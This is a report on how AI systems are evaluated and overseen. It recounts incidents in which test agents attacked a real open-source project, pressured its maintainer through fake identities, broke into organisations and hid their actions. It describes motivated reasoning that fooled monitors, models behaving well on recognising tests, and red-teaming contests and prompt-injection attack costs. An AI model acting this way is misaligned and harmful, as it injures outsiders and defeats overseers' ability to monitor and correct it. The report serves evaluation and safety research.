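In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the challenge. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

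The first alert within AISI came from general security monitoring, which on the morning of July 28 flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The first warning came from an alarm set off by the agent's use of Tor, not from the evaluation's score or from anyone reading a transcript. This was partly luck, because the alarm wouldn't have gone off if the agent hadn't needed Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The misconduct had begun on July 25, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

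Someone outside AISI may well have been suspicious earlier. AISI doesn't say when the maintainer refused the code, but it does report that when someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The agent must still have been running then, so the challenge came at most an hour after the alert and quite possibly before it. The outsider's task was simpler because the suspicious code came with a request to approve it, while AISI's staff had 122 runs to supervise.

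Reading a few transcripts might have helped too. AISI eventually found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs by combining automated scans with expert reading. Someone who read ten transcripts at random would have had about a 59% chance of picking at least one of those runs, but only an 8% chance of picking the most serious one.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October 1, it had added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

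### Why ordinary questions would not have revealed it

AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October to ask why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited a summary of the model's work up to the attack to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

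With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds, so it would have scored well on a test made up of questions about right and wrong. But when the researchers let it continue with the task, it kept attacking, even with 16 edits. After they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

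The researchers also read the reasons the model gave. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and measured how often each model used them. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They interpret this as a kind of motivated reasoning. The pattern is hard to see in any single argument, since a weak argument may just be a mistake.

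Once people knew what kind of situation caused the problem, an automated test could reproduce it. AISI generated 100 varied scenarios and used Claude Opus 5 to simulate them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 0% to 8% of runs.

The low rates aren't entirely reassuring, because Anthropic's newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They considered that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The original incident raised a similar question, since Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated, but they were real people.

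### What AI readers found in Anthropic's records

Anthropic had similar incidents and didn't know about them for months. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic found the break-ins only after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led it to review 141,006 old evaluation runs.

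AI did much of this searching. Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which describes how an AI agent's search of the transcripts led to the three incidents but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The agent missed them because its search covered the wrong files. Anthropic came across these runs in August while gathering the complete set of transcripts that METR needed for an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

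The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Human readers can't match this kind of search for a known type of incident. At ten minutes per flagged transcript, they would have needed over 1.5 million hours, or more than 750 years for one person working full time.

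But the scan checked for only one type of problem. Claude didn't review the other 98% of the transcripts, so it would have missed a model that misbehaved without leaving signs of internet access. Anthropic also had to decide to look for internet access, and did so only after another incident had shown that it mattered.

Anthropic saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe when it tested the model before release. The incidents happened in exercises where the model was told it had no internet access but did have it because of a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with such conflicting signals and no permitted solution. Anthropic has now added one, which will help with this problem and perhaps with closely related ones.

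### When the reader believes the model

Reading a transcript can also mislead people. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. In September, the company withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have used what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

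In the later investigation, which used better evidence, researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results it had received, without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

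A new automated monitor that Anthropic tested had the same weakness as the people. It reads a model's reasoning after the event, and Anthropic found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It would have caught the other incidents. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

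Given the experiment with separate copies, a reviewer, human or AI, could take the precaution of judging what the agent did and saw before reading its explanation. The explanation would still be useful. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning and describe it as crucial to understanding the incident, but they warn that there is no clear way to verify it.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another's actions and reasoning, but several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Human readers rely on the same written reasoning, so they would probably lose some of their ability to investigate too.

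### A check that found nothing new

Anthropic also tried an extra review of a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of its models' training. It was looking for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In its list of former goals, Anthropic describes the target as egregious inconsistencies "that Claude itself can detect", so Claude presumably did the checking.

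In October 2026, Anthropic reported that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat on another sample also flagged nothing. The company no longer runs the check routinely, which saves effort and is reasonable if the existing reviews are good.

We can learn very little from the result about problems that both kinds of review missed. Suppose the existing reviews had caught 40 problems and the new check caught 20, all of them among the 40. A standard method for estimating the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 40 × 20 / 20, or 40. That would mean there was nothing left to find. But the method assumes that the two reviews miss problems independently. If there were another 30 problems too subtle for either review to recognise, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 40.

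A model can also go wrong without any egregious item in its training data. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning but couldn't find a single root cause. Anthropic could get better evidence about how well its reviews work by running them like an auditing game, planting some subtly harmful examples in the training data sample and counting how many each review caught.

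## How much expert work is built into an automated evaluation?

Most automated evaluations of professional work rely on a lot of work that experts did beforehand. In OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, doctors decided what a good answer to each question should contain, and a model only checks whether an answer contains it. Models can now draft much of this material, especially when they have an expert's version to adapt. In published comparisons, however, people still write better criteria than models working from scratch.

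### How HealthBench uses its doctors

HealthBench tests how well AI models answer health questions. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

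*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, explains the scoring. Each criterion describes something an answer might contain and gives it a number of points, positive if it is desirable and negative if it is an error or a safety risk. A model grader checks the answer against one criterion at a time. The score is the total points for all the criteria that apply, divided by the highest possible total.

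Suppose someone writes that their father has had a tight chest and an aching left arm for 20 minutes. A chatbot tells them to call an ambulance immediately and keep him sitting down. Three invented criteria might work like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +9 | Yes | 9 |
| Warns against driving to the hospital | +5 | No | 0 |
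| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | No | 0 |

The score is 9 / (9 + 5), or 64%. If the answer had also suggested waiting, it would have lost 8 points and scored (9 − 8) / 14, or 7%. Choosing the points is as much a medical judgement as choosing the wording. With 5 points for the ambulance instead of 9, the original answer would score 50%.

OpenAI also had physicians check whether answers met particular criteria, so the grader can be tested against their judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1's macro F1, which weights performance on met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.709 out of 1.

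An analysis of 60,896 of these judgements found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. That implies more agreement than the 55% to 75% range, so the two figures must use different calculations. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Test writers could therefore prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing facts, but only a few, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

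Newer graders do better. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader set-ups on 997 verdicts that physicians had reviewed and settled. The best was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with a balanced F1 of 0.851. All nine scored above 0.756, the figure for two physicians compared with each other.

The best grader was probably only about as good as one doctor at this task. The researchers compared the graders with a settled verdict, but they compared each physician with another physician who could also be wrong. Two doctors who are each right 86% of the time and make their mistakes independently will agree about 76% of the time, as the physicians did here. The task is also much narrower than assessing a whole answer, because someone has already decided what to look for.

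Some designers also use experts to guide the grading. *Xpertbench* (2026) has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each professional task, and its grader receives examples of experts' assessments.

### A fault that no criterion covers

Suppose the chest pain answer also recommends aspirin, but at ten times the usual dose. None of the three criteria mentions aspirin, so the score is still 64%. The evaluation misses a dangerous error even though the grader applied every criterion correctly.

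In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss clinical errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert a single error into each one, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and scored both versions with the original rubric. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark, the most common result was no change in score.

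The researchers also calculated how often the original answer scored higher, counting ties as half. The result for HealthBench was 0.599, where 0.5 would mean that the rubric scores didn't distinguish the two versions. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They all agreed that some kinds of error, such as wrong doses, could have this effect, but the rubrics were particularly bad at catching those errors. The reviewers saw the answers in pairs, so the study doesn't show how many errors they would have noticed in a single answer.

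HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' work, did worse than HealthBench even though at least three physicians reviewed every example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). About a third of the examples involve physicians deliberately trying to make models fail (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). But Farrow and colleagues counted an average of only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench, so an unexpected error had fewer chances to affect the score.

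Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the grader catch 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also often flagged real studies as fabricated. Another test used answers whose errors the rubrics had missed. A program searched for evidence on each claim and caught about 78% of the errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flagged claims may have been real mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified the original answers.

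### Turning clinical judgement into yes-or-no questions

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding fixed false beliefs called delusions. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion could strengthen it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise this and other unsafe responses.

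The researchers consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. After a trial, they refined the questions that human raters had answered inconsistently. Two people then answered all seven questions for each of 64 chatbot responses, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.80, and discussed their differences to reach a consensus.

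Agreement with this consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote of the three reached 0.74, slightly worse than Gemini alone, because the two weaker graders could outvote Gemini.

These results look much better than results from broad rating scales. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models and people barely agreed on a 10-point scale, and the Stanford psychiatrists often disagreed with each other on five-point ones. A grader using a scale has to decide what matters, how much it matters and which number to give, while a yes-or-no question can leave the grader to decide only whether something is present. The wording still matters. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished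 the delusion, which is harder to define.

Some of the disagreement has moved from grading responses to writing the questions. A therapist could agree with all the grader's verdicts and still object to what the seven questions count as unsafe. They treat it as unsafe to challenge a delusion or to give any advice except a referral, yet the paper also cites guidelines that tell clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs.

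The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. The kappas therefore measure how closely models match non-clinicians applying clinicians' rules, on responses to just 16 messages. The study is good evidence that such rules can make grading more consistent, but weaker evidence that the graders would agree with a psychiatrist.

Written rules haven't always been enough for models to match experts' judgments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The leading general models of 2024 matched only about two thirds of the experts' labels. Those models are now old, but a developer still needs to check that a grader can apply the rules it receives.

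### Why averaging graders keeps a shared blind spot

Many evaluators combine several graders to reduce errors, which works when the graders make different mistakes. Suppose a reply deserves 2 out of 5 for empathy. If three graders give it 1, 2 and 3, the average is right. If all three overrate warm language and give it 4, 4 and 5, the average is 4.3, and adding more graders with the same bias won't help.

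*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) argues that current models share this weakness. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 3,000 chatbot messages from mental health, companionship and coaching conversations, and a psychologist graded a small sample. The rubric capped empathy at 3 for replies that only performed warmth. In the largest disagreements, the models gave such replies 4 or 5 and the psychologist gave them 1 or 2. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to training that rewards models for being warm, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

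The blind spot seems specific to replies that sound caring but are hollow. Across the whole sample, the three models' average empathy score was only 0.21 points higher than the psychologist's, and Claude's was lower.

Gemini's leniency was a separate problem. Gemini marked 9.7% of replies to users in crisis as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. Weighting the models equally would have carried this leniency into the average, so Keeman and Keeman gave Gemini only 10% of the weight for crisis handling. They also adjusted the other weights, guided by the psychologist's ratings, and trained a small grader on the corrected scores.

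Changing the graders' weights can't fix an error that all of them make. In one conversation, a user was at immediate risk of self-harm, and the chatbot responded warmly but didn't get them help. The psychologist gave the reply 0 for empathy, while the lowest score from the three models was 4, so no weighted average of the models' scores could be below 4.

The trained grader agrees with the corrected scores more closely than the model it started from did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.64 on the overall score. But those scores depend on one psychologist, who also helped design the test and rated crisis handling in only about 11 messages. Keeman and Keeman chose to be stricter than the psychologist on two qualities, because the psychologist had admitted being lenient on them. They call their results directional and don't yet claim validated agreement with people.

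### The human part of an automated attack

Automated attackers also use work people did earlier. People wrote the contest scenarios that OpenAI reused to test GPT-Red and the eight bounty questions that Anthropic gave to Anvil. People had also decided what would count as success, although the programs were better at finding ways to achieve it.

An automated attacker can also contain more detailed expertise. *MHSafeEval* tests AI counsellors with simulated clients. It uses a grid of seven kinds of harm, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence, and four roles a counsellor can play in causing them. Psychotherapy experts endorsed the grid. The simulated clients' beliefs and emotional patterns come from 58 profiles in a clinically curated collection.

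The program keeps the most harmful conversation it has found for each of the 28 combinations. This steers the search toward combinations where it has found little harm and helps it avoid repeating one successful attack. But the grid includes only seven kinds of harm, so nothing directs the search toward an eighth.

### Can models write the rubrics themselves?

Model-written rubrics have been worse than human ones in direct comparisons. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, using either their own rubrics or ones that people had written from the instructions alone. The models were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics. Giving them more computation to write their own did little to close the gap.

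The models were especially bad at identifying unstated requirements. For example, someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors probably needs rest breaks and accessible routes. However, the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. They tested models including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and today's best models may do better.

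A bad rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which simple model-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. It also reports that different models write quite different rubrics for the same task. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a small model failed to reproduce the physicians' detailed clinical criteria for HealthBench.

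More elaborate automatic methods are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. The program then looks for missing requirements, partly by writing answers that satisfy the rubric and asking another model what is wrong with them. Finally, it removes misleading criteria. The resulting rubrics ranked answers more like expert rubrics did, with 9% better alignment than the best rival method. This doesn't show that automatic methods match experts, and measuring alignment with expert rubrics gives no credit for noticing something the experts left out, such as the aspirin dose.

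Rubricon could also remove a criterion that experts care about, because it deletes any criterion that the weaker model passes more often than the stronger one by over 10 percentage points. In CounselBench, GPT-5 recommended specific medication far more often than any other model. If GPT-5 were the stronger model and one of the others the weaker, GPT-5 would pass "does not recommend specific medication" 53% of the time on average, and the weaker model would pass it at least 90% of the time. Rubricon would tend to delete the criterion, even though the experts had chosen to test for this failure. Tkachenko and colleagues expect that experts may edit and validate the rubrics, which could catch such a deletion.

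Models do much better when they adapt expert work. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 searched the web and proposed changes to 1,030 translated criteria. Specialists accepted its version for 80.7% of them, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% themselves. Other physicians, who didn't know where each criterion came from, then approved 93.6% of the results. The physicians may have accepted some plausible drafts they wouldn't have written.

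A quick reading could easily miss some of the remaining faults. In one, the model had inserted the name of a Japanese institution into a criterion about a service that doesn't exist in Japan. GPT-5.5 also tended to add detail, while the physicians removed duplicates, split criteria that combined several requirements and changed the points. This difference was partly the researchers' choice, since they had told the model not to change the points.

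The physicians' original rubrics had faults too. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first aid, and another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. A model could probably help find contradictions like these.

### Evaluations from a short description

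Tools such as Anthropic's Petri and Bloom generate whole evaluations from a short description, so people no longer need to write every test situation. But someone still has to decide what to describe. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI could generate 100 scenarios about delivering malicious code to outsiders because it already knew this could happen.

The description also has to define what counts as a failure. A request to test for "inappropriate medical advice" leaves unclear whether a chatbot may mention that SSRIs are a common treatment for OCD, and clinicians disagreed about a similar sentence in CounselBench. A program could generate thousands of realistic conversations and still grade them by a definition that many clinicians would reject. An expert could prevent this by reviewing a few borderline examples before the program generates the rest.

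### What needs to be renewed

Medical criteria need updating when guidelines change. Hisada and colleagues mention Japan's 2025 high blood pressure guidelines and its 2026 policy on catch-up HPV vaccination. Criteria may also need changing for use in another country. A chest pain question in HealthBench came from Brazil, and its translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. All 54 answers from 18 models failed that criterion. When the researchers changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 passed.

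Such errors can be hard to see in overall results. When the grader assessed the same answers with both versions of the rubric, its verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and 7.3% of the unchanged ones, where the grader was inconsistent. Yet the ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same. Grading with an out-of-date rubric may therefore penalise correct advice but still identify the best model.

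Other inputs become obsolete as AI improves. A criterion that every model meets no longer helps to compare them, and attacks that worked on an old model may all fail on a new one. Physicians' answers may also stop being a useful upper limit. On HealthBench Professional, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians outscored physicians who answered questions in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access.

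Developers also need to test a new grader before replacing an old one, even if the new model is generally more capable. In the Japanese study, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the physicians' settled verdicts less well than the much smaller Qwen model did. An old grader can also become outdated. The grader Farrow and colleagues used was especially likely to call a real study fabricated if the study had appeared after the grader's training data ended.

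## What does each kind of evaluation cost, and how are the two combined?

A model can grade an answer for a few cents, while an expert needs several minutes. The cost of finding failures is harder to compare because published figures for people and programs leave out different things. A common-sense way to combine the two is to have a model screen everything and experts read what it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. This works well for common failures, but a sample of any affordable size reveals little about a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

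### What contests pay for

Public contests provide the most detailed figures for human attackers. The security company Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, which OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red. Anthropic's contest to get past its classifiers, also in the table, had just over 300,000 interactions.

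| Contest | Prizes or rewards | Per attempt | Successes | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 | $0.10 | Over 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | $0.15 | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| Anthropic's classifiers | $55,000 | $0.18 | 4 rewarded teams | $13,750 |

An attempt cost about the same in all three contests, but a success cost thousands of times as much in Anthropic's, where succeeding was far harder. The cost per success also depends on the target model within a single contest. In late 2025, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 15 cents per attempt, that is about $29 per success against Claude and $1.70 against Gemini.

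Prize money is also a poor measure of labour costs. Each of the two Gray Swan contests paid an average of about $86 per participant, regardless of how long people worked. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the top seven shared $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. Most of the 500 or so participants must have earned nothing. If the 464 people in the late-2025 contest had each worked ten hours at $50 an hour, their labour would have cost $232,000, or about $27 per success.

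Human testing may be getting more expensive. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000. That is over seven times the late-2025 prize pool, though the new contest was also Gray Swan's largest. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now runs beginner challenges and awards training certificates, and the prize money doesn't include the cost of this kind of training.

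### What automated attacks cost

The cheapest published automated attacks cost less per attempt than the contests did. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a cost of 6.7 cents per attack in a small run of about 42 conversations. Most of that money paid for the targets' replies.

Systems that search for new methods cost more up front. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite an attack program, taking about 15 hours and $116 to produce two sets of 200 attacks. A five-day search in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for computer hardware. These figures exclude the researchers' time and sometimes part of the computing. For example, the $20 reported in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) excludes the subscription for the model it used most.

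Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red at the scale of a production model, so it cost far more than $116.

### Why cost per attempt misleads

Costs per attempt are hard to compare because what counts as an attempt varies. In the late-2025 contest, people could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attacks, so the prizes came to 15 cents per attempt but 59 cents per submission. An automated search may make hundreds of attempts that nobody expects to work, because each one helps it choose the next.

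Cost per success has a similar problem, because successes can be near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a reworded copy would still count as another success. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

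Suppose a program finds 1,000 working attacks for $100, but they all exploit the same two weaknesses. That is 10 cents per working attack and $50 per weakness. If a tester charges $200 and finds five weaknesses, each one costs $40. A developer who looked only at cost per working attack would choose the program, although the tester found more weaknesses per dollar. None of the published figures above count distinct weaknesses, so they can't show which method costs less per weakness, the measure that matters most.

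### When a high fixed cost pays off

An attacker that takes many model calls to develop is worth building if its owner will use it often enough. The March 2025 experiments of Zhou and colleagues show how to calculate this, though the models are now old. Against Llama 3.1 70B, their system, AutoRedTeamer, used 82 calls to develop attacks and then 14 per test case. A rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, used about 60,000 for development and then only 8 per case. At six fewer calls per case, it needs almost 10,000 test cases to make up the difference. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoDAN-Turbo would never catch up, because it used 258 calls per case while AutoRedTeamer used 12.

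After an initial $116, AutoRISE's finished attacks can be reused to test another model for about $1 to $3. Testing one model therefore costs around $118 in total, but testing 20 costs about $8 per model.

These savings last only while the attacks keep working. *Agent Against Agent* warns that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often transfer poorly to other targets, and the stored human attacks from late 2025 all failed against GPT-5.6. An attacker that can adapt to a new target should stay useful for longer than a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, so it can spread the cost over several models, and the attacks also help make the next model more robust. A company that tests one customer service chatbot twice a year would get neither benefit.

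Human evaluators' work can also be reused. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from their contest, and OpenAI describes turning red teamers' findings into evaluations it can rerun.

### The price of a grade

*StealthBench* (2026), which tests whether hacking agents can work without attracting attention, cost $345.42 for 771 runs, including verdicts from three model graders on each. Grading added about 18% to the cost of a run, or 7 cents for the three verdicts together. In AutoRISE, where the targets gave single replies, grading was the main expense, at 54% to 72% of the spending.

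The best figure for expert time comes from CounselBench, the mental health study by Li and colleagues. The median professional took 82 minutes to rate 20 answers, or 4.1 minutes each, and the middle half took between 52 minutes and just over three hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, one expert's rating of one answer costs $4.10, nearly 60 times the price of the three model verdicts. Using five experts per answer, as CounselBench did, would cost about $20.

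The experts did more for that money than the model graders, because they also marked problem passages and explained their ratings. The comparison leaves out accuracy, and a 7-cent grade is poor value if the grader misses the failure the evaluation was meant to find.

### Screening with a model and reading a sample

Suppose a developer has 10,500 chatbot answers, and a model grader flags 500 of them. Screening costs $735 at 7 cents an answer. Experts then read all 500 flagged answers and a random 300 of the 10,000 unflagged ones. At the pace of CounselBench's experts, the flagged answers take about 34 hours and the sample about 20. Reading all 10,500 would take more than 700 hours.

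The experts find no failures in the sample, but there may still be some among the other 9,700 unflagged answers. If 1% of unflagged answers were failures, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate among unflagged answers is no higher than about 1%. When a sample contains no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

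A failure rate of 1% would still mean about 100 failures among 10,000 unflagged answers. If the experts had found one failure in the sample, the best estimate would be 33 failures among the 10,000, and the upper bound would rise to about 160.

The bound also holds only if the experts recognise every failure they read. If they notice only 80%, finding no failures in a sample of 300 is about as informative as finding none in a perfectly read sample of 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%, or 125 failures. Longer material also takes more expert time. CounselBench's answers were short, but an agent's transcript can run to dozens of pages. At an hour each, reading a sample of 300 transcripts would take 300 hours.

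The developer can also choose how readily the grader flags responses. When Gautam and colleagues rewrote their graders' rubric, the share of flags that were correct rose from 66.5% to 91.3% on average, but the share of harmful responses caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. This suited them because false alarms would have rewarded their attack program for attacks that hadn't worked. A developer whose experts read every flagged response may prefer the original rubric, because the experts can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but will probably never see a failure that the grader passed.

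### When the failure is one in 10,000

A random sample will probably miss a very rare failure. If the 10,000 unflagged answers contain a single dangerous one, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the experts would have to read 9,500 answers, which would take about 650 hours.

If the chatbot is in constant use, the developer may want to show that the grader misses fewer than one failure in 10,000 unflagged answers. By the same approximation, experts would need to read 30,000 answers and find no failures. This would take 2,050 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person, and the result might not hold for a new version of the chatbot.

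Experts can find more failures with the same effort by targeting their sample. In the earlier case with 100 missed failures, suppose that 60 are among 500 answers the grader nearly flagged and the other 40 are scattered among the remaining 9,500. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about three of the missed failures. If the experts instead read 200 of the nearly flagged answers and 100 of the rest, they would expect to find about 24.

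But they would then know less about the larger group. Even if the 100 answers read from that group contained no failures, its failure rate could still be 3%, or 285 failures. The developer must also weight the results, because each near miss that the experts read represents 2.5 answers and each of the others represents 95. Dividing 24 failures by 300 answers without weighting would give a missed rate of 8%, when the true rate is 1%.

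Targeting near misses first is sensible if the grader tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. But near misses won't include failures that the grader passes with high confidence, and leading models missed nine out of ten of those in one of the studies described earlier.

Evaluators can also make the rare failure more common, as AISI did with the scenarios it generated after the Mythos 5 incident. If a failure occurs in one of every 20 runs of such a scenario, 60 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers then learn that the model can fail in that way and have examples to study, but they don't learn how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

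### How organisations divide the work in 2026

In the documents that organisations have published, automation mostly handles volume, while people set the standards and deal with the difficult cases. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the approach used by Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics, and a model grader judged the replies of six models. At one reply per prompt from each model, that is about 11,000 replies, which would take experts some 760 hours to judge at CounselBench's pace.

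Scale uses two scores to decide how serious a finding is. Graders first score the user's request, before reading the reply, because a harmless reply can make a bad request look innocent. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Scale advises having cyber experts judge whether something a coding agent has built is dangerous.

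The grader flagged under 1% of replies from each of the two best models (at most 18 of 1,849), so experts who read only flagged replies would see almost none of what these models wrote. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining failures may be in unflagged replies, which makes the random sample more important.

Gray Swan's contests also use automated judging first. In most of the late-2025 scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model grader checked whether the agent's reply to the user hid that action. In the spring 2025 contest, AI systems made the first judgement and AISI's experts were available to rule on appeals. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, in which the participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. The public contests use only models with safeguards, but Kahn reports that some of the private ones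 use models without their usual safeguards.

Developers often use both human and automated attackers on the same model. Reflection, an AI company, tests its Beam model both with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and in the public contests. The contests had run six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

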